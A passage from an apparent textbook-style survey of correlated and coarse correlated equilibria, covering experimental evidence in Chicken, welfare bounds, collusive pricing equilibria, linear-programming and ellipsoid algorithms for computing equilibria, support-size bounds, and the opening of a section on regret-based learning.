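| Very good | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | No | 6.80 | 59.9% | 58.0% | 5.35 |

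The "expected match" column shows how often actions would have agreed with the advice if participants had ignored it and played the mixed Nash equilibrium. Over all rounds, they followed the good and Nash recommendations significantly more often than expected, but not the bad or very good ones. In the last five rounds, obedience rose to 76.2% for the good recommendations and fell to 50.8% for the very good ones. Participants seem to have learned that a recommendation to yield was not worth following when the other player was very likely to yield.

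Even the good recommendations brought little benefit. Players earned 5.44 with them and 5.39 in the rounds without recommendations, and Duffy and Feltovich found no significant differences in payoffs between the four treatments. Individuals followed good recommendations almost three-quarters of the time, but both members of a pair followed them in only 53.1% of cases. As a result, 14% of games ended in a crash, which the mediator never recommended.

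The weak response to bad recommendations is consistent with the theory. Obeying them is a best response if the other player obeys, but it is also an equilibrium for both players to ignore the mediator and play a Nash equilibrium. In this game, each player's expected payoff is 5.4 in the mixed Nash equilibrium and 4.8 when both obey the bad recommendations.

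## Coarse correlated equilibrium and the deviations it allows

Participants in those experiments saw their recommendation before they decided whether to follow it, as players do in a CE. In a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), players have to decide earlier. The mediator announces the distribution $p$, and before the draw each player either agrees to follow the recommendation, whatever it turns out to be, or commits to one fixed action. The distribution is a CCE if no player gains by committing while the others follow their recommendations. For every player $i$ and every action $b$,

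$$\sum_a p(a)\,u_i(a) \;\ge\; \sum_a p(a)\,u_i(b, a_{-i}).$$

Committing to a mixed strategy would not help either. In an ε-CCE, with payoffs again between 0 and 1, no player gains more than ε by committing.

The condition that defines a CCE is older than the name. In 1957 Hannan studied a player who repeats a game many times and wants to do at least as well on average as the best single action would have done. Moulin and Vial introduced the condition as an equilibrium concept in 1978. In *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012) use the name "Hannan set" for the set of CCE, the joint distributions that meet this condition for every player.

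### Advice that nobody would follow after hearing it

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, suppose the mediator picks each of the three ties with probability 1/3. Players who follow the advice always tie and earn 0. A player who instead commits to any one move faces rock, paper and scissors equally often and also averages 0, so the distribution is a CCE.

The distribution is not a CE. A player told to play rock knows that the opponent has also been told to play rock, and gains 1 by switching to paper. A player who commits to paper in advance also gains 1 when the advice would have been rock, but loses 1 when it would have been scissors. The gain and the loss cancel because the CCE condition depends only on the total across all recommendations.

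Unlike in a CE, every player here wants to disobey after hearing the advice, so the mediator needs a way to hold them to their agreement, such as choosing actions for everyone who has signed up. Without such an arrangement, CCE is hard to defend as an account of rational play in a single game. It makes more sense in Hannan's setting, where the distribution is a record of past rounds and a player asks whether one fixed action would have done better.

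### With two actions the difference disappears

If every player has only two actions, every CCE is a CE. Suppose a player's actions are $a$ and $b$. Committing to $b$ makes no difference when the recommendation would have been $b$, so the whole gain comes from the draws that recommend $a$:

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a, a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(b, a_{-i}) - u_i(a, a_{-i})\big].$$

The CCE condition requires this to be at most zero, which is the same as the CE condition for a player who hears $a$ and considers switching to $b$. Swapping $a$ and $b$ gives the other CE condition, so the two definitions impose the same inequalities.

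In Chicken, therefore, the coarse correlated equilibria are the same as the correlated equilibria, and the highest average payoff is still 5.25. With two actions per player, an ε-CCE is a 2ε-CE, because a player who swaps the two actions gains the sum of what they would gain by committing to each one.

### Dominated actions

One action strictly dominates another if it earns more whatever the other players do. A CCE can recommend a strictly dominated action, but a CE cannot, because a player who heard that recommendation would switch to the action that dominates it.

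Suppose two players each earn 1 if they match on action 1 or on action 2, and 0 otherwise. The row player also has an action 1′, which works like 1 but costs the row player 0.1:

| | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **1′** | 0.9, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **2** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let the mediator recommend (1′, 1) half the time and (2, 2) half the time. The row player averages 0.95 by following the recommendations. Committing to 1 or to 2 earns only 0.5, because the column player plays each of these half the time, and committing to 1′ earns 0.4. The column player earns 1 by following the recommendations and 0.5 by committing to either action. So this is a CCE, although the mediator recommends the dominated action 1′ half the time.

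The row player accepts the advice because knowing when to match on 1 and when to match on 2 is valuable. The deviations allowed in a CCE do not let a player keep this information while replacing 1′ with 1. The distribution would still be a CCE if the penalty for playing 1′ were a full point, as much as the players earn by matching.

Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that a CCE can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions. The example extends to this case if both players have a lower-payoff version of each action and the mediator recommends (1′, 1′) or (2′, 2′) with equal probability. Each player then earns 0.9, while committing to a fixed action earns at most 0.5. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, construct learning algorithms whose play converges to CCE of this kind.

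But if one of a player's actions strictly dominates all the others, every CCE must recommend that action with certainty, because committing to it beats any advice that sometimes recommends something else. *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2022) proves this for games with very large populations. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only CCE is mutual defection. In the matching game, action 1 dominates 1′ but not 2, so the row player has no single action that is always best.

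Brandl (2026), in *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, shows that although CCE tolerates dominated actions, it can survive the duplication of an action when CE does not. Suppose the row player earns 1 for (top, left) or (bottom, right) and 0 otherwise, while the column player always earns 0. The mediator always recommends "top" to the row player and picks left or right for the column player with equal probability. This is a CE, because the row player expects 1/2 from either action. Now add an exact copy of "top", and let the mediator sometimes recommend the copy instead, but only when the column player goes right. A row player who hears the copy knows that the column player will go right, and switches to "bottom". The distribution is therefore no longer a CE, but it is still a CCE, because a player who commits in advance can't use that information.

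Brandl proves that CCE is the only solution concept that is unaffected by such relabelling, always recommends a dominant action when there is one, and satisfies a few further conditions of coherence and continuity. No solution concept satisfies all the conditions if the requirement about dominant actions is replaced with a requirement never to recommend a dominated action. CE meets this new requirement, but only because it depends on what each recommendation reveals.

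### Two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, any CCE yields a Nash equilibrium. Let $A$ be the row player's payoff matrix, $p$ a CCE, and $v$ the row player's expected payoff under $p$. Let $x$ and $y$ be the marginals of $p$, the overall probabilities that the mediator recommends each row and each column.

The row player cannot gain by committing to any row $i$, and the column player, who earns $-v$, cannot gain by committing to any column $j$. So

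$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,y_j \le v \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_i A_{ij}\,x_i \ge v \ \text{ for every } j.$$

Suppose the players randomise independently, using $x$ and $y$. Averaging the first set of inequalities with weights $x_i$ shows that the row player earns at most $v$. Averaging the other set with weights $y_j$ shows that the row player earns at least $v$, and therefore exactly $v$. No row earns more than $v$ against $y$, and no column pushes the row player below $v$ against $x$. Neither player can gain by deviating, so $(x, y)$ is a Nash equilibrium.

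The same argument works for approximate equilibria. If each player can gain at most ε by committing, every row earns at most $v + ε$ against $y$, and $x$ earns at least $v - ε$ against every column. The marginals of an ε-CCE are therefore a 2ε-approximate Nash equilibrium. An exact CCE of a two-player zero-sum game assigns probability zero to strictly dominated actions, because every Nash equilibrium does.

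Hartline's summary in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) is that Nash equilibrium, CE and CCE are equal in these games. This is true of the payoffs and the marginals, but not of the joint distributions. The uniform draw over ties in rock-paper-scissors has the right marginals, 1/3 for each move, but is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a CE.

The proof depends on the same number $v$ appearing in both sets of inequalities, which happens only when one player's gain is the other's loss. In the matching game above, the row player's marginal puts probability 1/2 on a dominated action, so this marginal cannot be part of any Nash equilibrium.

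### How the concepts fit together

Committing to a fixed action is a special case of a swap function, so every CE is a CCE. Since every Nash equilibrium is a CE,

$$\text{Nash} \subseteq \text{CE} \subseteq \text{CCE}.$$

Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria (CCE) coincide for product distributions. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *V-Learning* that the definition of CCE is that of Nash equilibrium without the requirement of a product distribution.

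| Concept | Allowed distributions | Deviations that must not pay | Inequalities for a player with $m$ actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Product only | Any fixed action, and hence any swap function | $m$ |
| CE | Any | Any swap function | $m(m-1)$ |
| CCE | Any | Any fixed action | $m$ |

Hartline separates all three equilibrium concepts with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which each player gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and −6 for a tie. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player picks every move with probability 1/3 and averages −2, because a third of the games are ties. A mediator who draws uniformly from the six combinations without a tie raises both averages to 0. A player told to play rock then expects paper or scissors with equal probability. Against these, rock averages 0, scissors −2.5 and paper −3.5, so the player has no reason to switch, and the draw is a CE.

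If the mediator uses only (scissors, paper) and (paper, scissors), each half the time, following the advice still averages 0. Committing to rock also averages 0, and the other two commitments do worse, so this is a CCE. It is not a CE, because a player who hears "paper" knows that the opponent will play scissors and can turn a loss into a win by playing rock.

#### Choosing the set of deviations

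Fixed actions and swap functions are two choices among many. Let $\Phi_i$ be any set of functions from player $i$'s actions to player $i$'s actions. A joint distribution $p$ is a Φ-equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every function $\phi$ in $\Phi_i$,

$$\sum_a p(a)\,u_i(a) \;\ge\; \sum_a p(a)\,u_i(\phi(a_i), a_{-i}).$$

If each $\Phi_i$ contains only constant functions, the Φ-equilibria are the CCE, and if it contains every function, they are the CE. Adding functions to $\Phi_i$ can only shrink the set of equilibria. Every CE satisfies the inequality for any $\phi$, so a Φ-equilibrium always exists. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) discusses intermediate choices, such as the linear functions, for games in which each player has too many strategies to list. The sets $\Phi_i$ can also differ between players,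 so one player may respond to each recommendation while another may only commit in advance.

Each inequality changes only one player's action, however large the sets are, so none of these concepts covers a deviation that several players agree on. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is a Φ-equilibrium for every choice of Φ, although both players would gain if they both cooperated.

### Bounds on lost welfare

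Coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium, so it allows more outcomes, some of which may be bad for everyone. One measure of how bad is the price of anarchy, the players' total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost of any outcome. For many games, the known bounds on this ratio are as good for CCE as for Nash equilibrium.

The reason is a condition that Roughgarden called smoothness. Let $c_i(s)$ be player $i$'s cost in outcome $s$, and $C(s)$ the sum over all players. A game is $(λ, μ)$-smooth, for some $μ < 1$, if every two outcomes $s$ and $s^*$ satisfy

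$$\sum_i c_i(s^*_i, s_{-i}) \;\le\; λ\,C(s^*) + μ\,C(s).$$

Each term on the left is the cost to one player who switches alone from $s$ to their part of $s^*$. Now let $s^*$ be the outcome with the lowest total cost, and draw $s$ from a CCE. No player can lower their expected cost by committing to $s^*_i$, so adding up over the players gives

$$\mathbb{E}[C(s)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i c_i(s^*_i, s_{-i})\Big] \;\le\; λ\,C(s^*) + μ\,\mathbb{E}[C(s)].$$

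Rearranging shows that the expected total cost is at most $λ/(1-μ)$ times the optimum. The proof uses only one deviation per player, to a fixed action, so the CCE condition suffices.

Road traffic is the standard application. Suppose each driver picks a route, and the delay on a road with $x$ drivers is $ax + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are not negative. If a road has $x$ drivers in outcome $s$ and $y$ in the optimum, each of the $y$ drivers who switched to it alone would find at most $x + 1$ cars there. For whole numbers,

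$$y(x+1) \le \tfrac53 y^2 + \tfrac13 x^2,$$

and applying this to every road shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth. The total delay in any CCE is therefore at most $(5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2$ times the minimum. In some road networks a pure Nash equilibrium already reaches this ratio, so moving from Nash equilibrium to CCE does not make the worst case any worse.

Piliouras and colleagues argue that such guarantees are more limited than they seem. The bound of 5/2 requires $b \ge 0$. A machine that takes one second for its first task and two for each further task, including reset time, has the cost function $2x - 1$. This is positive and increasing for every possible load, but with such functions the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even with two players who have two strategies each. The objection is serious for anyone who fits cost functions to data, but it applies equally to Nash equilibria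 and CCE, so it is no reason to prefer one to the other.

They also show that an outcome can meet a smoothness bound while every player does worse than they could have guaranteed alone. This cannot happen in a CCE, because following the advice must be at least as good for each player as committing to the mixed strategy with the best guarantee.

### Collusive prices

The case against CCE is stronger in markets, because sellers can use correlation at the expense of buyers. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, consider two sellers who have no costs and set prices simultaneously. Every buyer buys from one of them. A seller who charges $p$ while the other charges $r$ attracts a share $1/(1+e^{p-r})$ of the buyers, and so earns

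$$\frac{p}{1+e^{p-r}}.$$

In the only Nash equilibrium, both sellers charge 2, split the market and earn 1 each. Nisan and Zerah prove that for any price $V$ above 2, there is a CCE in which both sellers always charge at least $V$.

In their construction, both sellers charge $V$ most of the time and a much higher price $H$ occasionally, with probabilities that make the two prices contribute equally to expected profit. Take $V = 3$ and $H = 21$. Both sellers charge 3 with probability 7/8 and 21 with probability 1/8, and each earns

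$$\tfrac78 \cdot \tfrac32 + \tfrac18 \cdot \tfrac{21}{2} = 2.625.$$

A seller who wants to undercut the other has to commit to one price. The best low price, about 2.8, attracts a few extra buyers when the other seller charges 3 but gives up most of the profit when the other charges 21, and earns an average of about 1.70. The best high price, about 18.2, earns about 17.2 when the other charges 21 but attracts almost nobody otherwise, and earns an average of about 2.14. Both averages are below the 2.625 a seller earns by following the arrangement, so the arrangement is a CCE.

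It stops being an equilibrium if the sellers see their recommendations before deciding whether to follow them. A seller told to charge 21 would charge 18.2 and earn 17.2 instead of 10.5. No CE can keep prices far above 2. If the sellers choose from a finite list of prices with gaps of at most ε, repeatedly deleting dominated prices leaves only those within 2ε of the competitive price, and a CE never recommends a deleted price.

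This collusion is compatible with the welfare bounds. Buyers in this market buy at any price, so a higher price only moves money from them to the sellers. The sellers are the only players, and a bound on the players' total cost does not limit harm to anyone else.

The market is artificial in one respect, since real buyers stop buying if the price rises far enough. Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, allow demand to fall with price in any way and assume that the cheaper seller serves the whole market. When two sellers have equal costs, some CCE gives each of them at least $1/(4e^2)$, or about 3.4%, of what a monopolist would earn. For several standard demand functions, they computed that the best CCE for the sellers gives each about $1/e$, or 37%, of the monopoly profit. A cartel that split the monopoly profit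 equally would give each 50%. In any CE, by contrast, each earns no more than a single seller would by serving the whole market at one price step above cost.

Prices can stay high if only one of the two sellers satisfies the CE condition. Maiti and colleagues give an example in which one seller has no profitable swap function, the other has no profitable fixed price, and both still earn a constant fraction of the monopoly profit. With three or more sellers, prices come down if at least two satisfy the CE condition. The maximum total profit in a CCE also falls exponentially as the number of sellers grows, and in the paper's calculations it was negligible with more than five.

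Whether a CCE permits high prices also depends on how buyers respond. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) computed CCE for a market in which demand changes linearly with the sellers' prices, and all of them were close to the Nash equilibrium.

Even where collusive CCE exist, sellers may not end up in one. Nisan and Zerah simulated two standard learning algorithms that guarantee only the CCE condition. Both settled on competitive prices in simulations of a million rounds with 15 possible prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) proves a similar result for a class of such algorithms when the cheaper seller takes the whole market. These algorithms avoid prices that have done badly on average, which is more than the CCE condition requires. A regulator who knew only that two pricing algorithms satisfied that condition could not rule out collusion.

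One remedy is a slightly stronger concept, the "co-undominated" CCE, which *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) defines for two players. It excludes any action for which some alternative does at least as well against everything the opponent actually plays, and better against something. This eliminates the arrangement with prices 3 and 21, since 18.2 earns more than 21 against both, and the CCE that recommends 1′ in the matching game. The refined concept is still weaker than CE because it allows the uniform draw over ties in rock-paper-scissors, where each move beats something the opponent plays.

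## Computing the relaxations by linear programming

The inequalities that define CE and CCE are linear in the probabilities of the action combinations, so linear programming can find both. With $n$ players and $m$ actions each, there are $m^n$ unknown probabilities, which must be non-negative and add up to 1. A CE must also satisfy $nm(m-1)$ incentive constraints, one for each player, recommended action and alternative, while a CCE needs only $nm$, one for each player and fixed action. For two players with 100 actions each, there are 10,000 unknowns, with 19,800 incentive constraints for CE and 200 for CCE.

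### Chicken as a linear program

Let $p_{YD}$ be the probability that the mediator tells the row driver to yield and the column driver to dare, and name the other three probabilities in the same way. The four incentive constraints are

$$2p_{YD} \ge p_{YY}, \qquad p_{DY} \ge 2p_{DD}, \qquad 2p_{DY} \ge p_{YY}, \qquad p_{YD} \ge 2p_{DD}.$$

The first condition applies to a row driver who hears "yield". Daring instead would gain 1 if the other driver yields and lose 2 if the other dares. The second applies to a row driver who hears "dare", and the last two are the same conditions for the column driver. The crash probability $p_{DD}$ is now a separate unknown, so every term is linear.

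A linear program can also maximise any linear function of the probabilities. The drivers' total payoff is $12p_{YY} + 9p_{YD} + 9p_{DY}$, and its maximum is 10.5, the familiar 5.25 each. The constraints themselves give a short proof of this. Add 3/4 of the first and 3/4 of the third to the total:

$$12p_{YY} + 9p_{YD} + 9p_{DY} + \tfrac34(2p_{YD} - p_{YY}) + \tfrac34(2p_{DY} - p_{YY}) = 10.5\,(p_{YY} + p_{YD} + p_{DY}) \le 10.5.$$

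The added terms cannot be negative in a CE, so the total payoff is at most 10.5. The multipliers 3/4 solve the dual program. Minimising the total instead gives 7.2, or 3.6 each, so the drivers' average payoff in a CE of Chicken lies between 3.6 and 5.25.

A mediator can use the same method for other goals, such as minimising the chance of a crash or maximising the worse-off player's expected payoff. The second goal needs one more unknown, $t$, which the program maximises subject to each player's expected payoff being at least $t$. Barman and Ligett (2015) point out in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* that, when the input is the full payoff table, a linear program of polynomial size finds the best CE or CCE for any linear goal. Finding a Nash equilibrium that maximises the total payoff is NP-hard even with two players.

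### Payoffs with many digits

Until November 2026, the guarantees for linear programming depended on how many digits the numbers in the program had. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the ellipsoid method, the first polynomial-time algorithm for the problem, runs in "weakly polynomial" time. If the payoffs have more digits, each arithmetic operation takes longer, and the algorithm may also need more operations.

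A strongly polynomial algorithm uses a number of operations that is polynomial in the number of unknowns and constraints alone, and it keeps its intermediate results from growing too long. Whether linear programming had such an algorithm was, according to Huiberts, one of the two big open problems in optimization. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* that OpenAI released one on 24 November. The same month, Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) used one of its constructions in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* to solve a class of zero-sum games played on graphs.

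For a game in table form, the number of arithmetic steps needed to find a CE or CCE is therefore bounded in terms of only the numbers of players and actions, however many digits the payoffs have. Polynomial-time algorithms for finding these equilibria already existed, so the new algorithm improves the guarantee without changing which problems count as tractable.

### Too many players for a table

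A game with ten players who each have ten actions has $10^{10}$ combinations of actions, and the linear program has one unknown for each combination. The program has only 900 incentive constraints for CE and 100 for CCE.

Because there are so few constraints, some solutions give non-zero probability to only a few combinations. At a corner of the set of solutions, the number of non-zero unknowns is at most the number of constraints, not counting the requirements that probabilities be non-negative. Some CE therefore uses at most 901 of the ten billion combinations, and some CCE uses at most 101, but it is difficult to find out which ones.

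Many games this large have a short description, even though their payoff tables are too big to write down. A succinct game consists of a string of polynomial length and a polynomial-time algorithm that uses it to compute any player's payoff from any combination of actions. In a graphical game, each player's payoff depends on only a few neighbours. If each of the ten players has two neighbours, describing the game takes 10,000 numbers instead of 100 billion. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game with every other player and receives the sum of the payoffs, so the description takes 9,000 numbers. Road traffic also has a short description, because the delays depend only on how many drivers use each road.

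Papadimitriou and Roughgarden found a polynomial-time algorithm for computing a CE in succinct games that meet two conditions. First, the game must have polynomial type, meaning that the numbers of players and of actions per player are at most polynomial in the length of the description. Games played over time usually fail this condition, because each player has exponentially many complete plans. Second, the game must have the polynomial expectation property, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute any player's expected payoff when all players randomise independently with given probabilities.

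In the polymatrix game, a player's expected payoff is a sum of 900 terms, 100 for each opponent, so the property holds. It can fail in other succinct games. Suppose a player earns 1 if the other players' actions, read as "true" or "false", satisfy a given formula, and 0 otherwise. Each payoff is easy to compute. But if the others choose their actions by tossing fair coins, the expected payoff is the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula, and computing it would solve SAT.

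*The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (Hart and Nisan, 2013) proved that no efficient deterministic algorithm can find even an approximate CE if it can only look up payoffs for one combination of actions at a time. Under the same restriction, efficient randomised algorithms can find an approximate CE but not an exact one.

### Ellipsoid against hope

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's "ellipsoid against hope" algorithm uses the ellipsoid method, which decides whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution. The method starts with a ball large enough to contain a solution if there is one, and tests the ball's centre. If the centre violates an inequality, that inequality rules out at least half of the ball. The method encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid and repeats the process from the new centre until it finds a solution or the ellipsoid is too small to contain the solution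 set. Each step requires only one violated inequality, so the number of inequalities can be enormous as long as there are not too many unknowns.

The program for CE has few constraints and an enormous number of unknowns. Its dual has the opposite shape, and its meaning is easiest to see in the auxiliary game between a mediator and a critic from the proof that a CE exists. In the dual, the critic looks for non-negative weights $y^i_{ab}$ on the complaints "player $i$ should play $b$ after hearing $a$", such that for every combination of actions $s$,

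$$\sum_i \sum_b y^i_{s_i b}\,\big[u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) - u_i(b, s_{-i})\big] \le -1.$$

With such weights, the mediator would lose at least 1 whichever combination was drawn. No such weights exist, because the mediator can always reply with a product distribution that earns exactly zero. The algorithm runs the ellipsoid method on this hopeless system anyway:

1. The ellipsoid method tests a list of weights $y$.
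2. The algorithm computes the mediator's reply to $y$ from stationary distributions, as in the existence proof. Averaged over this product distribution, the left-hand sides of the inequalities come to zero. If $y$ satisfied every inequality, the average would be at most −1. So $y$ violates the averaged inequality, and the ellipsoid method uses this to shrink the ellipsoid.
3. After a polynomial number of rounds $L$, the ellipsoid is too small and the method concludes that there is no solution. This was clear from the start, but the run has reduced ten billion inequalities to $L$ averaged ones that also have no common solution.
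4. By linear programming duality, there are then weights $α_1, \dots, α_L$ for which the mixture of the mediator's $L$ replies satisfies every CE constraint. Finding them takes a linear program with only $L$ unknowns.

The polynomial expectation property makes the second step possible. The averaged inequality combines ten billion others, but the coefficient of $y^i_{ab}$ in it is the probability that player $i$ plays $a$, multiplied by the difference between the expected payoffs of $a$ and $b$. The output is a mixture of product distributions, so a mediator can easily sample from it by picking one of them and then drawing each player's action independently.

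#### The precision problem

In 2010 Noah Stein, Pablo Parrilo and Asuman Ozdaglar found a gap in the third step. The ellipsoid method must start with a large enough ball and end with a small enough ellipsoid, and both sizes depend on how many digits the inequalities contain. Averaged inequalities can have more digits than the original ones. The method may therefore miss a common solution to the $L$ averaged inequalities, in which case no mixture of the replies is a CE.

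Chicken illustrates the problem. The game is symmetric, so suppose that in each of the mediator's replies both drivers dare with the same probability $q$. The expected gain from obeying "yield" instead of daring is then $(1-q)(3q-1)$, counting only the draws in which a driver hears "yield". The gain from obeying "dare" is $q(1-3q)$. Adding the first to twice the second gives

$$(1-q)(3q-1) + 2q(1-3q) = -(3q-1)^2.$$

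In a CE, both gains must be non-negative on average over the mixture, which requires $q$ to be exactly 1/3 in every reply. If the replies have $q = 0.33$ and $q = 0.34$, no mixture of them is a CE. The critic can satisfy both averaged inequalities by putting weight 5,000 on the complaints about "yield" and 10,000 on those about "dare".

An algorithm might still happen to produce exactly 1/3. But Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar constructed a symmetric game with three players and two actions each in which the required probability is irrational, so no algorithm that produces mixtures of symmetric product distributions with rational probabilities can find an exact CE of that game. They also adapted the method to find an ε-CE in time polynomial in the length of the game's description and $\log(1/ε)$. An ε-CE would be enough for most purposes, but a game with rational payoffs always has an exact CE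 with rational probabilities, because a CE is the solution of a linear program.

Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2010), in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, solved the problem by replacing each product distribution with a single combination of actions. If the left-hand sides average zero over the product distribution, at least one combination has a left-hand side of zero or more, which violates its inequality. To find one, the algorithm takes each player in turn and fixes an action that keeps the average at zero or above while the players not yet fixed still randomise. With ten players and ten actions each, it tries at most 100 actions.

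Suppose the critic in Chicken puts weight 1 on each of the four complaints. The mediator's product distribution then has each driver independently yield or dare with probability 1/2. The left-hand sides sum to −2 if both yield, 3 if exactly one dares and −4 if both dare, so the average sum is zero. If the row driver yields, the average rises to 1/2, so the algorithm fixes that action. It must then choose dare for the column driver, since yielding would give −2. The result is (yield, dare), which is an equilibrium by itself. In larger games, the algorithm usually has to collect many action combinations before some mixture of them is a correlated equilibrium.

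The ellipsoid method now receives only original inequalities, so the standard precision bounds apply. The final linear program has one unknown for each combination found, and its solution is an exact CE with rational probabilities. In the game with ten players, this CE uses at most 901 combinations.

The algorithm is mainly of theoretical interest. Jiang and Leyton-Brown's bound on the number of rounds grows with the sixth power of the number of complaints. They count 1,000 complaints in a game of this size, so the bound exceeds $10^{18}$ rounds. They note that a more careful analysis would lower the bound.

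### Finding a good equilibrium

Finding the best CE is no harder than finding any CE when the game is given as a payoff table, but it is often harder in succinct games. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden proved that finding a CE with the highest total payoff is NP-hard in several classes of succinct games, including graphical, polymatrix and congestion games. In symmetric and anonymous games, finding such a CE takes polynomial time.

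Adding a goal changes the dual program. Let $w(s)$ be the total payoff from a combination $s$. The dual now looks for weights $y$ and the smallest number $λ$ such that, for every $s$,

$$w(s) + \sum_i \sum_b y^i_{s_i b}\,\big[u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) - u_i(b, s_{-i})\big] \le λ.$$

In Chicken, $λ$ is 10.5 and each player's incentive constraint for "yield" has weight 3/4. To run the ellipsoid method on this program, an algorithm has to find a combination of actions whose inequality is violated, whenever such a combination exists. The sum still averages zero under the product distribution, but $w(s)$ need not be large. If all the weights are zero, incentives play no part and the task is to find the combination with the highest total payoff, which can still be NP-hard.

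One might hope to find a CE or CCE that is at least fairly good. Barman and Ligett show that even this is NP-hard in general. They start from a succinct game in which it is NP-hard to decide whether any combination has a total payoff of at least $T$, and give each of the $n$ players an extra action, which we can call opting out. The payoffs in the new game are as follows:

- If nobody opts out, the players share the original game's total payoff equally.
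- If exactly one player opts out, that player earns $T/n$ and the others earn nothing.
- If several players opt out, each of them earns $δ/n$ and the others earn nothing, where $δ$ is at least $T/n$ but less than $T$.

Everyone opting out is always an equilibrium, with total payoff $δ$, because a player who returned alone would earn nothing. If some combination in the original game reaches $T$, the best such combination is also an equilibrium, since each player earns at least $T/n$ and could get only $T/n$ by opting out.

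If no combination reaches $T$, everyone opting out is the only CCE. A player who commits to opting out gains whenever the advice has nobody opt out, because an equal share of the total is less than $T/n$. The player also gains whenever the advice has only others opt out, because the player would otherwise earn nothing. An algorithm that decides whether the new game has a CCE with a total above $δ$ would therefore solve the original NP-hard problem.

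Since $δ$ can be as low as $T/n$, the best CCE may be $n$ times as good as the worst, and even then it is NP-hard to find one better than the worst. The same is true of CE and of approximate equilibria. A mediator who can compute some equilibrium of a large game therefore cannot, in general, promise the players a better one. In some games, however, such as traffic games with linear delays, even the worst CCE is within a constant factor of the best outcome.

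Barman and Ligett also found cases in which a good equilibrium can be computed efficiently. If an algorithm finds a combination that nearly maximises the left-hand side of the dual inequality, their method turns it into an algorithm for computing an ε-CE with a total payoff within ε of the best. This works in aggregative games, where each player's payoff depends on their own action and a short summary of everyone's actions, such as the total output of an industry.

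### How few combinations are enough

An equilibrium that uses few combinations of actions is easier to store, check and sample from. The bound that gave 901 for ten players doesn't help when there are two players with $N$ actions each, because it allows up to $1 + 2N(N-1)$ combinations and only $N^2$ exist. Approximate equilibria can use far fewer combinations.

For an ε-CCE, the sampling argument for approximate Nash equilibria works again, this time with $k$ combinations drawn from any CCE. There are only $2N$ fixed actions to which a player could commit, and some sample leaves none of them with a gain above ε once

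$$k > \frac{2}{ε^2}\ln(2N).$$

With 10,000 actions per player and ε = 0.1, this is 1,981 combinations out of 100 million.

For an ε-CE, the same argument has to cover $N^N$ swap functions per player, which makes the bound on $k$ too large to be useful. It is better to use the ε-approximate Nash equilibrium of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta, which is also an ε-CE. Each player has a list of about $\log N/ε^2$ actions, and pairing every action on one list with every action on the other gives about $\log^2 N/ε^4$ combinations, or about 4.5 million in the same example.

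This construction does not use correlation, but Soleymani, Jaillet and colleagues proved in *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (November 2026) that using it cannot greatly reduce the number of combinations in the worst case. Some games need $\log^2 N/ε^4$ combinations, up to a constant factor, for any small ε that does not shrink too fast as $N$ grows. The previous lower bound was $\log N/ε^2$, which is the correct order for CCE.

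The hard games are zero-sum, and a coin toss decides who wins in each cell. A row player who hears a recommendation knows that the column player will use one of the columns that the mediator pairs with it. If there are only about $\log N$ such columns, one of the $N$ random rows probably beats all of them. If there are $s$ equally likely columns, the best row still wins by an average margin of about $\sqrt{\log N/s}$. To keep this margin below ε, the mediator has to pair each row with about $\log N/ε^2$ columns. The same argument applies to the column player, so each column also needs about $\log N/ε^2$ rows. Multiplying the two numbers gives the bound. The payoffs from obeying cannot be high enough to offset this margin for both players, because one player's gain is the other's loss.

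Finding a CE with the smallest possible support is hard too. Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, cite an earlier proof that the problem is NP-hard.

The lower bound also limits how fast players can reach an approximate CE through repeated play. A record of $k$ rounds contains at most $k$ different combinations of actions, so in the hard games the record cannot be an ε-CE until the players have played on the order of $\log^2 N/ε^4$ rounds.

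## Reaching the relaxations through repeated play

Finding a CE or CCE by linear programming requires knowing every player's payoffs. Players who know only their own payoffs can also reach one by playing the same game many times and adjusting to what happens. The correlation comes from their shared history, so they don't need a mediator to send recommendations.

### Two kinds of regret

Suppose $n$ players, each with $m$ actions, play a game for $T$ rounds, with payoffs between 0 and 1. In round $t$, a player uses a mixed strategy $x^t$ and then learns $u^t(a)$, the expected payoff that each action $a$ would have earned against the other players' strategies in that round. The player's expected payoff is $v^t = \sum_a x^t(a)\,u^t(a)$.

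External regret is how much more the player would have earned with the best single fixed action:

$$\max_b \sum_{t=1}^T \big[u^t(b) - v^t\big].$$

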